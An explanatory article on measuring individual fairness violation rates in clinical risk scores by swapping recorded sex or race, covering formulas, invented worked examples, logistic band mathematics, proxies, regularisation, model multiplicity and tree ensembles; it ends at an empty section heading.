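# Individual fairness violation rates for clinical risk scores when sex or race is changed

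## What the violation rate measures and how it is computed

A clinical risk score is a formula or model that turns a patient's data into a probability, a number of points or an urgency level. Diagnostic scores estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, and prognostic scores estimate the chance that the patient will develop one. Some need only a few inputs, while others are machine-learning models that, according to *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, take in hundreds. To measure a score's individual fairness violation rate, an auditor changes only the recorded sex or race of each patient, runs the score again, and reports the share of patients whose result changes.

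At a routine check-up, a doctor enters a white woman's age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking history, sex and race into a calculator, which returns an 8.6% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The clinic's guideline recommends a cholesterol-lowering drug at 10% or above, so the doctor doesn't prescribe it. The 10% line is the decision threshold, the score at or above which a clinical action is recommended. If the doctor changes only "female" to "male", the calculator returns 12.9%, and the guideline recommends the drug. These figures are invented, but calculators commonly work this way. *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* (2023) examined three widely used calculators and traced their effects on care to this same step, where a score is compared with a guideline's threshold.

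Sex and race are protected attributes here, meaning that unequal treatment based on them is legally or ethically suspect. An attribute swap changes one of them in a patient's record and leaves every other input the same.

### Group fairness and individual fairness

Most work on fairness in medicine compares groups. In *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) use the example of an intensive-care alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One test of group fairness checks whether the alarm goes off for the same share of Black and white patients. Another checks whether it catches the same share of the patients who develop sepsis in each group, and raises false alarms equally often among those who do not. A third, calibration, checks whether a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to 20 cases in 100 in both groups. Gao, Chou and colleagues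 (2024) point out in *What is Fair?* that medical researchers seldom use the first test, because many diseases are more common in one group, as multiple sclerosis is in women. All of these tests need only predictions, outcomes and group labels, so nobody has to run the score a second time.

Individual fairness is the principle that people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar results. Group statistics can miss violations of this principle because they are averages, in which differences can cancel out. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes loan software that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, even though the software applies different rules to the two groups. Violation rates can also miss differences between groups. A score that uses neither sex nor race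 as an input has a violation rate of zero because changing them does not affect the result, but *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* found that such calculators can still have very different consequences for men and women or for different racial groups.

### From similar people to a swapped record

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle into an inequality. Let x and y be two people, and let M be a classifier that assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome. Write Mx for the probabilities that x receives. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

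D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the distance between the two people, judged for the task at hand, and D is the distance between their results. D may not exceed d, so patients who are nearly alike must receive nearly the same result. The inequality restricts the score little when patients differ widely.

The result then depends on the distance d, which is hard to specify. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Gao and colleagues find no agreed standard for it in health care. In *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) judge that choosing a distance on ethical grounds is almost as tricky as defining fairness.

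An attribute swap avoids most of this difficulty because it uses only pairs whose distance the auditor can set in advance. In a footnote, Dwork and colleagues require that d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and themselves, but they allow two different people to be at distance zero. An auditor may therefore place a patient's record and a copy with only the sex or race changed at distance zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, and since D cannot be negative, it must also be zero, which means the two records must receive the same result. Some authors, including Castelnovo and colleagues, multiply d by a constant, but the result is the same because any multiple of zero is zero.

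Gao and colleagues describe a simple choice in which the distance between two people is 0 if they match on everything except the protected attribute, and 1 otherwise. If the distance between results is also 0 for the same classification and 1 for different ones, only pairs at distance 0 can violate the inequality, because results can't differ by more than 1. The swap therefore tests only a small part of individual fairness, and doesn't show how the score treats two real patients who are similar but not identical. Setting the distance to 0 also assumes that sex or race should make no difference to the result, a medical judgement that is very much open to dispute for some diseases.

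### The two formulas

Let Sᵢ be the score of patient i as recorded and Sᵢ′ the score after the swap. Let n be the number of patients and t the decision threshold. Write 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. The recommendation for patient i is then Rᵢ = 1{Sᵢ ≥ t} before the swap and Rᵢ′ = 1{Sᵢ′ ≥ t} after it. The threshold rate is the share of patients whose side of the threshold changes:

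threshold rate = (1/n) × Σ 1{Rᵢ ≠ Rᵢ′}

The tolerance rate is the share of patients whose predicted risk moves by more than ε, where ε (epsilon) is the tolerance, the largest change that the auditor does not count as a violation:

tolerance rate = (1/n) × Σ 1{|Sᵢ − Sᵢ′| > ε}

Castelnovo and colleagues flip the attribute, run the model on the altered data and average the absolute change in the decision. Each decision is 0 or 1, so the absolute change is 1 when the decision flips and 0 when it does not, and the average equals the threshold rate. The tolerance rate also fits the inequality above. It sets the distance between the patient and the altered copy to ε instead of zero, uses the plain difference in predicted risk as D, and counts the patients for whom the inequality fails.

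For a score that assigns urgency levels, the usual analogue of the threshold rate counts any change of level.

### The computation, step by step

1. Choose the patients, and leave out those for whom a swapped record makes no clinical sense.
2. Score every patient as recorded.
3. Change the recorded sex, leave every other input alone, and score again.
4. Restore the sex. Change the recorded race to each of the other categories in turn, and score each copy.
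5. Change sex and race together, once for each other race category, and score each copy.
6. For each type of swap, count the patients who cross the threshold and the patients whose risk moves by more than ε.
7. Split the changes by direction, separately for each swap.

The table applies these steps to six invented patients, using the 10% threshold from the check-up example. Patient 1 is the woman from that example. The score, also invented, multiplies a baseline from the clinical measurements by 1.5 for men, by 1.25 for Black patients and by 0.8 for Asian patients. These multipliers have no medical meaning and only make the arithmetic easy to check. Risks are percentages, and bold marks a result on the other side of the threshold from the original.

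| Patient | Recorded as | Risk as recorded | Sex swapped | Race swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White woman | 8.6 | **12.9** | **Black 10.8**; Asian 6.9 | **Black 16.1**; **Asian 10.3** |
| 2 | White man | 12.3 | **8.2** | Black 15.4; **Asian 9.8** | Black 10.3; **Asian 6.6** |
| 3 | Black woman | 2.5 | 3.8 | White 2.0; Asian 1.6 | White 3.0; Asian 2.4 |
| 4 | Black man | 12.0 | **8.0** | **White 9.6**; **Asian 7.7** | **White 6.4**; **Asian 5.1** |
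| 5 | Asian woman | 16.0 | 24.0 | White 20.0; Black 25.0 | White 30.0; Black 37.5 |
| 6 | Asian man | 8.4 | 5.6 | **White 10.5**; **Black 13.1** | White 7.0; Black 8.8 |

Swapping sex moves patients 1, 2 and 4 across the threshold, so the threshold rate for sex is 3 in 6, or 50%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the tolerance rate is 5 in 6, or 83%, because only patient 3 moves by less than that. With a tolerance of five points, it drops to 1 in 6, or 17%. Patient 5 shows why the two rates can differ. Her risk rises by eight points, the largest change in the group, but she was already above the threshold, so the guideline recommends the drug either way. Conversely, a patient whose risk moves from 9.9% to 10.1% crosses the threshold with a change of only 0.2 points. Outside medicine, *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured both the share of decisions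 that flip and the average size of the change in score for AI agents that check the quality of contact-centre calls, and showed that neither measure makes the other redundant.

Either change of race moves Patient 6 over the threshold, but changing his race and sex together does not, because the lower multiplier for women cancels the increase. Changing both attributes can therefore produce fewer violations than changing one, and an audit that tested only the combined change would miss this violation.

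One of the three women crosses upward when her recorded sex is changed to male, and two of the three men cross downward when theirs is changed to female. In all three crossings, the male version of the patient gets the drug and the female version does not. The race swaps are easier to misread because the direction varies with the new category. Both crossings into "Black" are upward, both into "Asian" are downward, and the two into "White" go one each way. Pooling them gives three upward and three downward crossings, which hides these differences.

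Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, make this point about clinical AI agents and recommend a signed test on the pairs that disagree. If the swap had no systematic effect, each disagreeing pair would be equally likely to go in either direction. Three out of three would then go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so the results for the six invented patients don't show that sex has a systematic effect. Six out of six would go in the same direction about 3% of the time. The signed test can miss opposite effects in different patients because they can cancel out, so an audit needs both the number of disagreeing pairs and their direction.

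### Choices that change the number

When a race variable has more than two categories, an auditor can compute the violation rate in at least two ways. The first is to count a patient if any of the race swaps changes the result. In the table, this counts patients 1, 2, 4 and 6, a rate of 67%. The second is to average over all the swaps, of which 6 in 12 cross the threshold, a rate of 50%. The first rate measures the share of patients whose result depends on their recorded race at all. Adding a category to the form can raise this rate but never lower it, because each extra category is one more chance to cross the threshold. The second rate measures how often a single change of category changes the result, and it gives a rare category the same weight as a common one. Two published rates for race are comparable only if the auditors used the same categories and the same way of counting.

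The choice of patients matters at least as much. Patients 3 and 5 sit far from the threshold, and no swap in the table changes their recommendation. An auditor who left them out as uninteresting would report a threshold rate for sex of 3 in 4 instead of 3 in 6. Both figures are correct, but only 3 in 6 describes the whole clinic. Some exclusions are hard to avoid. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage by language models, excluded obstetric patients from the start and then removed 22 other sex-linked cases from 9,368, leaving 9,346 pairs. These exclusions are sensible, since changing a pregnant patient's sex to male does not produce a useful test case, but the resulting rate covers only presentations that either sex could have.

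Then there is chance. If an auditor scores every patient of a clinic with a fixed formula, the rate for those patients is exact. An interval becomes necessary when the patients are a sample and the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about others. For a violation rate p measured in n patients, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Thirty violations in 300 patients give a rate of 10% with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 6.6% and 13.4%. The six patients in the table are far too few for this approximation. An exact calculation for 3 violations in 6 patients gives an interval from about 12% to 88%.

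The shortcut also fails when the auditor finds no violations. With p = 0, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would wrongly imply that no patient could be affected. The correct upper limit is the largest true rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of finding no violations. If the true rate is 1%, each patient has a 99% chance of showing no violation, and the chance of seeing none in 300 patients is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 patients is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of patients, so an auditor would need about 3,000 patients without a violation to lower it to 0.1%.

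Both calculations treat the observations as independent, but often they are not. The two race swaps of patient 4, for example, both start from the same blood pressure and the same distance to the threshold. The triage records overlap slightly in the same way, since the 9,368 cases of Young and Matthews come from 9,327 visits, 41 of which appear twice. A common remedy is to resample whole patients many times, keeping all of each patient's swaps together, recompute the rate each time, and take the interval from the spread of those rates.

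### Where the measurement comes from

The violation rate comes from software testing rather than medicine. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that tests software for discrimination. It measures the causal discrimination score, which is the fraction of inputs for which changing one or more chosen characteristics changes the output. When race is the chosen characteristic, this is the threshold rate with any change counted. When sex and race are both chosen, an input counts if changing either or both changes the output, so adding characteristics can never lower the score. In the table above, the combined score would be 67%, even though the double swap alone gives 50%. The definitions assume yes-or-no outputs, but the paper allows for a function that decides when two numerical outputs differ enough to matter, as the tolerance does in the second formula.

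Unlike a clinical audit, Themis draws its inputs at random from everything the software's input form permits, so a medical version could generate a 20-year-old with arterial disease typical of an 80-year-old. Galhotra and colleagues therefore also define an apparent score, which applies the same count to a chosen population, such as a bank's customers. A violation rate computed on real patients is an apparent causal discrimination score.

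Themis also uses the margin of error given above to decide when to stop. It runs a minimum number of tests before first checking the margin, then keeps generating tests until the margin falls below a set limit. The minimum helps prevent it from stopping far too early, but the formula still gives a margin of zero when no violations have been found.

The experiments covered 20 versions of eight decision systems, which predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a person was a good credit risk. Twelve of the versions came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of these, a decision tree designed to be fair with respect to gender, gave men and women the favourable prediction at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. Yet changing the gender field changed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs, and changing race changed it for 38.40%. Galhotra and colleagues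 also prove that the gap between groups can never exceed the causal score when both cover the full range of possible inputs. Some of their figures exceed this limit (one system has a group gap of 8.90% for gender and a causal score of 7.20%), presumably because Themis estimates both from samples. The limit does not hold for real patients because men and women who come to a clinic differ in blood pressure, smoking and much else, so a score can flag one sex more often without responding to the sex field at all.

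Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) used nearly the same count on the same income-prediction task in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. They made four copies of every record, one for each combination of two genders and two race categories, Caucasian and non-Caucasian. Their gender and race consistency is the fraction of people for whom all four copies receive the same classification. Subtracting it from 1 gives the violation rate, the share of people whose result changes under at least one swap. An ordinary neural network had a consistency of 0.865, or a violation rate of 13.5%. Their training method, SenSR, penalises a model for responding to gender and race. It reduced the violation rate to 1.6%, but balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on high and low earners) also fell, from 82.9% to 78.9%.

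One competing method in that comparison removed the gender and race directions from the data before training and reached a perfect consistency of 1.00, which is a violation rate of zero. But when Yurochkin and colleagues ran a second swap, changing "husband" to "wife" or the reverse, the same model changed its answer for 13.2% of people. The relationship field is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it, so a violation rate of zero holds only for the fields that the auditor changed. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a model so that a second model cannot guess the protected attribute from its output. It improved group fairness, more than halving a measure of the gap in correct positive predictions between men and women, but it made individual fairness worse by raising the violation rate from 13.5% to 15.9%.

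### The same count under newer names

Software testers have moved on from Themis and the consistency scores, and now search for violations instead of estimating how common they are. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, call a record whose prediction changes under a swap an "individual discriminatory instance", and their method searches for as many of these as possible. This kind of search is good for finding faults, but its yield is not a violation rate, because it focuses on areas where violations are likely instead of taking an unselected sample of patients.

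Clinical audits call this rate the "counterfactual flip rate." Bellibatlu and colleagues define it with the same formula as the threshold rate and apply it to yes-or-no actions such as admitting a patient or prescribing an opioid. Young and Matthews use the term for changes in urgency level after a gender swap, and add a ratio that compares how often the female version of a patient is rated less urgent with how often the male version is. Both audits test language models, which can change their answer even when the record is unchanged, so the raw rate needs to be compared with how often the answer changes when the same record is run again.

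Other studies use measures that are similar to the violation rate but not the same. *mFARM* (2025) documents a clinical model whose answer changed from yes to no when only the demographic details changed. However, its baseline description gives no sex or ethnicity, so the comparison measures the effect of adding an identity rather than exchanging one for another. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* switches the sex and race categories of emergency patients and calls this counterfactual fairness. In its strict sense, that term also covers everything that sex or race would have caused in the patient's life. The paper reports the model's accuracy after the switch, which can stay the same even when many individual predictions flip, provided that as many change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

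## The mathematics of why the rate differs between models

Because the invented calculator above multiplies risk by 1.5 for men, a sex swap can change its recommendation only if the patient's risk as a woman is between 6.7% (the 10% threshold divided by 1.5) and 10%. Three of the six patients (1, 2 and 4) are in that band, and the violation rate is this share. The model sets the width of the band, but the threshold and the mix of patients determine how many people are in it, so two audits of the same model can produce very different rates.

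### The band formula

Many clinical risk scores are logistic models. A logistic model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to obtain the log-odds of the disease, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the risk. Let A be the swapped attribute, coded 0 or 1, let b be its weight, and let s be the sum of everything else. The log-odds are

s + bA.

On the same scale, a decision threshold t becomes h = ln(t/(1 − t)), which is −2.20 for a threshold of 10% and 0 for a threshold of 50%. Take b above zero. Every patient then has two possible scores, s when A is 0 and s + b when A is 1, and a swap exchanges one for the other. The recommendation changes exactly when the lower score falls short of the threshold and the higher one reaches it, so that s < h and s + b ≥ h. Together these conditions give

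h − b ≤ s < h.

The threshold rate is the share of patients in this band, whose width is b. If b is negative, the band runs from h up to h + |b| instead. *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states the same condition for changes to any input: a yes-or-no decision flips only if the score moves by at least its distance to the threshold.

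For illustration, imagine a clinic in which s follows a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 1.2 in both groups. The median patient with A = 0 has a risk of 4.7%. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the rate is

Φ((h + 3)/1.2) − Φ((h − b + 3)/1.2).

With b = 0.3 and a 10% threshold, the two terms are Φ(0.669) = 74.8% and Φ(0.419) = 66.2%, so the rate is 8.6%. The table gives the rate for other weights, for a 50% threshold, and for a clinic with younger patients, where the mean of s is −5 and the median risk is 0.7%.

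| Weight b | Swap from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by | 10% threshold | 50% threshold | Younger clinic, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 8.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 18.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 31.4% | 4.2% | 5.7% |

When the band is narrow, the rate grows roughly in proportion to the weight b. In the first clinic, a rate above 40% at the 10% threshold requires a b of about 1.3, which multiplies the odds by 3.7.

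### Thresholds and populations

The model with b = 0.3 is the same in every column, and in all three cases the swap changes each patient's odds by a factor of 1.35. Its rate falls from 8.6% to 0.6% when the threshold rises from 10% to 50% because few patients in this clinic have a risk close enough to 50% for the swap to move them across the threshold. The younger clinic has a low rate for the same reason.

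Comparing rates from different audits can therefore put models in the wrong order. The model with b = 1.0 has a rate of 4.2% at a 50% threshold, while the model with b = 0.3 has a rate of 8.6% at a 10% threshold, even though its weight is less than a third as large. Readers can use published rates to rank two models only if the auditors used the same threshold and similar patients. For plain logistic models, the weight b is a better basis for comparison because it depends on neither.

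The rate also depends on the spread of risk, and a wider spread can lower or raise it. If the standard deviation of s in the first clinic doubles to 2.4, the rate for b = 0.3 falls from 8.6% to 4.8% at the 10% threshold, because fewer patients have risks near that threshold. At the 50% threshold, the rate rises from 0.6% to 2.5%, because more patients have high risks.

The causal and apparent scores of Galhotra and colleagues can also differ for the same software because random inputs usually put a different share of people in the band than a real population does. Themis gives no confidence level for the apparent score, which is only as reliable as the developers' reasons for thinking the chosen population is representative.

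### When a proxy carries the weight

Two hypothetical models for the first clinic both use the 10% threshold. The first gives A a weight of 0.6. The second leaves A out and gives the same weight to a proxy Z, another item in the record that matches A in 95% of patients. Their log-odds are s + 0.6A and s + 0.6Z, so the two models give identical scores to 95% of patients. An attribute swap changes A but not Z, so the first model has a violation rate of 18.1% and the second has a rate of zero.

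Even among the other 5%, most patients get the same recommendation from both models. If the mismatches between A and Z are unrelated to s, the recommendations differ for 5% × 18.1%, or 0.9% of patients. A study would need a very large sample to show that one model is more accurate than the other. The average gap between the groups is also similar. People with A = 1 get 0.6 more log-odds than people with A = 0 in the first model and, through the proxy, an average of 0.54 more in the second.

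Something similar happens with real models. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how Dimanov and colleagues altered models until standard explanation methods gave the sensitive attribute an importance close to zero. The models remained unfair by several group measures. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) presents a test that searches inside a model for any expression that is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and influential on the result, and repairs those that exceed set limits. This test could flag Z in the second model, where swapping the attribute reveals no violation.

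### How correlated inputs divide the weight

Most models receive both the attribute and its proxies. If a model includes both A and Z, their weights could be 0.6 and 0, 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 each, and 95% of patients would get the same score under all three. If half of the patients have Z = 1, the even split gives a violation rate of 9.1%, half of the original 18.1%.

Only patients for whom A and Z differ provide evidence about the right division. A development sample of 1,000 would include 50 such patients, and in this clinic about five of them would have the disease. Five cases are far too few to identify the right division, so the model's division depends heavily on chance and on the fitting method.

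The main choice of method is regularisation, which penalises large weights so that the model does not fit noise. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. Suppose that A and Z were identical. Under ridge, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36 if one of them carries all of the 0.6 and 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if they share it equally, so ridge gives them equal weights. Under the lasso, the penalty is 0.6 either way, so the penalty does not favour either split. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves for linear regression that any strictly convex penalty, such as ridge or the elastic net, gives identical inputs equal weights, whereas the lasso allows any division between them.

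They also give a limit for inputs that are similar but not identical. If the elastic net gives two standardised inputs weights of the same sign, the difference between the weights, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes, is at most

(1/λ₂) × √(2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the inputs and λ₂ is the strength of the squared part of the penalty. With two groups of equal size and a proxy that is equally common, a 95% match is a correlation of 0.90 and the square root is 0.45. A 99% match has a correlation of 0.98 and a square root of 0.20. The closer the proxy and the stronger the penalty, the more evenly the two inputs must share the weight.

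Adding more proxies further reduces the attribute's weight. According to *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, ridge regression gives each of k identical inputs 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. If the record held A and four exact copies under other names, A would have a weight of about 0.12 and the violation rate would be about 3.6%.

When a model is fitted with the lasso, its violation rate can depend on chance. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated clinical data in which four inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.8, and found that the lasso and several related methods could select a subset of the four at random. This was hard to detect from accuracy, because with three disease events per input, the median C-statistic (the chance that a model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it) was 0.868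 for the lasso and 0.872 for ridge. If two teams applied the lasso to different samples of the same population, one model could therefore keep the attribute and the other the proxy.

A developer can also choose how a model divides weight between recorded sex or race and their proxies. The software package glmnet, which fits penalised linear, logistic and survival models and uses the lasso by default, lets developers penalise some inputs more than others. A heavier penalty on recorded sex or race shifts weight onto the proxies. This lowers the violation rate but barely changes most predictions. The rate is therefore a poor target, since a developer can lower it just to make a model look fair.

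### Equally accurate models that disagree

The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in this set give the same person different predictions.

The closest published counterpart to the two constructed models comes from criminal justice. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) studied models of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and measured how much a model's error grows when race and sex are shuffled between people. Among models that performed nearly as well as a reference model, the ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. A ratio of 1.00 means no reliance on race and sex, so a model could avoid relying on them and still be nearly as accurate as the reference model. For the factors that the paper calls "admissible", the ratio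 ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Shuffling differs from swapping each person's race or sex because many people get back the value they started with, and a rise in error is not a count of changed decisions.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) recommends choosing a good model that doesn't rely on race where one exists, but notes that in some datasets every good model may rely on race to some extent. Developers who don't look for such a model may end up with one that is more discriminatory than necessary. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work by Dai and colleagues showing that a model drawn at random from the Rashomon set can be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model in the set.

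Studies of clinical models have mostly compared predictions for patients without changing their sex or race. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, from 6,087 patients with suspected clots. All five used the same six inputs, including sex, and their C-statistics ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. One patient had a risk of 1.1% under ordinary logistic regression, 1.2% under a neural network, 2.8% under ridge regression, 10% under a support vector machine and 0% under a random forest. The usual threshold is 2%, so this patient counted as a suspected case under ridge regression and the support vector machine but not under the other three models.

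The ridge model in that study would probably also have a low violation rate in an audit, because it put all 6,087 patients above the 2% threshold. Swapping sex could hardly move anyone across the threshold, whatever weight the model gave to sex. Ordinary logistic regression had the same C-statistic, 0.84, but put 31% of the patients without a clot below the threshold, so swaps could change more results.

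Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five models on 22 inputs, again including sex, to predict deaths among 4,377 covid-19 patients in Brazil. The C-statistics were all 0.85 or 0.86. All five models classified the same 66.5% of the test patients correctly and the same 11.5% wrongly, so they disagreed about the remaining 22%.

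The disagreement can be just as large between versions of one established score. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) rebuilt QRISK2, which British doctors use to decide on cholesterol-lowering drugs, and added information in steps. The C-statistic stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. Yet among women whose first score was between 9% and 10%, just under the treatment threshold, the middle 95% of scores from the final version ran from 4.4% to 16.3%. The largest cause was an adjustment for the calendar year, since heart disease had become less common over time. This adjustment improved the information used, so not all of the variation is arbitrary.

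In medical imaging, changing only the random seed can change a model's predictions. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each classifier that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. All but two copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best. The copies disagreed on between 1.2% of images (blood cells) and 50% (breast ultrasounds). Copies of more accurate classifiers disagreed less, because copies can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong.

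Multiplicity and attribute swaps affect many of the same patients. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarises earlier findings that predictions vary most near decision boundaries and vary more for people from minority groups. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), models predicting violent reoffending with error within one percentage point of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians. Patients in the band are near the boundary by definition, so their recommendation may depend on both the recorded attribute and which of several good models the hospital bought.

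A violation rate thus describes one fitted model, and a retrained version may have a different rate. An auditor with access to the training data could retrain the model several times and report the range. A few models may be enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models, varied in both training data and settings, had a level of disagreement close to that of a set of roughly two million. However, its experiments measured disagreement between models, and violation rates may take more models to stabilize.

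### Interactions and separate equations

So far the attribute has added the same amount to every patient's log-odds. In a model with interactions, its effect depends on the patient's other inputs, x. For example, male sex might raise the risk a lot at age 45 but very little at 80. The weight b then becomes b(x), and the width of the band varies between patients.

When a model includes interactions, an average weight of zero no longer means a violation rate of zero. Suppose that in the first clinic the attribute's weight is +0.6 for half of the patients and −0.6 for the other half, with s distributed as before in both halves. At the 10% threshold, the violation rate is 18.1% in the first half and 13.1% in the second, or 15.6% overall. A model without interactions, fitted to the same patients, would give the attribute a weight close to zero, so its violation rate would also be close to zero.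 If the interaction is real, the model that includes it is more accurate despite its higher violation rate.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show that leaving out interactions can raise a model's error for some groups even when its overall error falls. They added sex and age group to a logistic model that screens for sleep apnoea, giving every member of a category the same fixed adjustment. The overall error fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

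Using a separate equation for each group is the extreme case of interaction, because every weight can differ between groups. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) derived one equation for women and another for men. Some cardiovascular scores also use separate equations by race. Changing the patient's group then runs the whole record through a different equation, so no single b describes the effect.

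In an invented example, a risk score uses one input, x, which follows a standard normal distribution. The log-odds are −3 + x for women and −2.6 + 0.6x for men. Women reach the 10% threshold at x = 0.80 and men at x = 0.67, so changing sex moves only patients between these values across the threshold, a violation rate of about 4.0%. Both equations give a risk of 11.9% at x = 1. A clinic that used 11.9% as its threshold would therefore measure a violation rate of zero, even though changing sex from female to male at x = −1 more than doubles the risk, from 1.8% to 3.9%.

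### Tree ensembles

Random forests and gradient-boosted models combine many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 70. If none of the questions is about the attribute being changed, the violation rate is zero. If some are, changing the attribute affects the score only for patients who reach one of those questions.

Suppose that a boosted model splits on sex in only one tree, and only for patients over 70, where the split shifts the log-odds by 0.5. If a fifth of the patients are over 70, and their s has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.2, then swapping sex moves 15.4% of them across the 10% threshold. No younger patients cross it, so the overall rate is 3.1%, but an audit in a clinic for younger adults would find no violations.

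*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) describes this geometrically. The questions divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same prediction. In the paper's loan model example, an applicant with an income of 500, an age of 40 and race code 1 is in a box that covers race codes 0 and 1. Changing the code to 0 does not change the score, but changing it to 2 moves the applicant to another box. With several race categories, the rate therefore depends on how the trees group them.

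Scores from a random forest also move in steps. The forest of Yusufujiang and colleagues had 1,000 trees, and the predicted risk was the share that indicated a clot, so the 2% threshold meant 20 trees. A swap that changed the output of two trees could move a patient from 18 trees to the threshold.

Software can check every box instead of a sample because there are finitely many. Zhao and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits for the share of all possible inputs whose result stays the same after a swap, which is 1 minus the violation rate over those inputs. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) looks for proofs that no swap can change the result. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) searches for single counterexamples, in this case two people who differ only in sex and get opposite, confident predictions from an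 income model. A proof is stronger than a sampled rate of zero because it covers patients the auditor has not seen.

Zhao and colleagues also let the auditor count only predictions above a chosen level of confidence. This can exclude the people whose predictions a swap would change. For a logistic model with b = 0.3 and a 50% threshold, requiring more than 60% confidence leaves out everyone within 0.41 log-odds of the threshold. A swap moves the log-odds by only 0.3, so the filtered rate is always zero.

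### Several cut-offs and the tolerance rate

A score with several cut-offs has a band below each one. If cut-offs at 5%, 10% and 20% divide patients in the first clinic into four risk categories, with b = 0.3, the three bands contain 9.9%, 8.6% and 4.7% of patients. The bands do not overlap, so 23.2% of patients change category, compared with 8.6% when the 10% cut-off is used alone. A five-level triage scale will therefore tend to produce more violations than a yes-or-no decision, even if changing sex or race affects the predicted risk no more strongly.

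For scores that count whole points, the band in which a swap changes the result is a set of totals. If sex or race adds one point and the threshold is five, a swap changes the result for exactly those patients who have four points from the other items.

The tolerance rate also depends on the level of risk, although it does not use a threshold. A small change of b in the log-odds changes a risk of p by approximately b × p(1 − p), which is largest at a risk of 50% and close to zero for very low risks. With b = 0.3 and a tolerance of two percentage points, a swap counts as a violation only if the lower of the patient's two risks is between 6.2% and about 92%. That gives a tolerance rate of 40.5% in the first clinic and 2.8% in the younger one.

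Patients at very low risk seldom count as violations, even when the model responds strongly to the attribute. With b = 1.0, a swap can raise a patient's predicted risk from 0.5% to 1.3%. That nearly triples the risk, but the 0.8-point change is within the tolerance. In screening programmes, where almost everyone is at low risk, a tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative difference between men and women.

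The choice of tolerance alone can also determine the rate. With b = 0.3, a tolerance of five points lowers the rate in the first clinic from 40.5% to 10.0%, and a tolerance of eight points makes it zero in any clinic, because a swap moves the risk by at most 7.5 points. Measuring the tolerance in log-odds would treat low and high risks alike, but in a plain logistic model every patient's log-odds change by exactly b, so the rate could only be 0% or 100%.

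## Published risk equations with race or sex swapped

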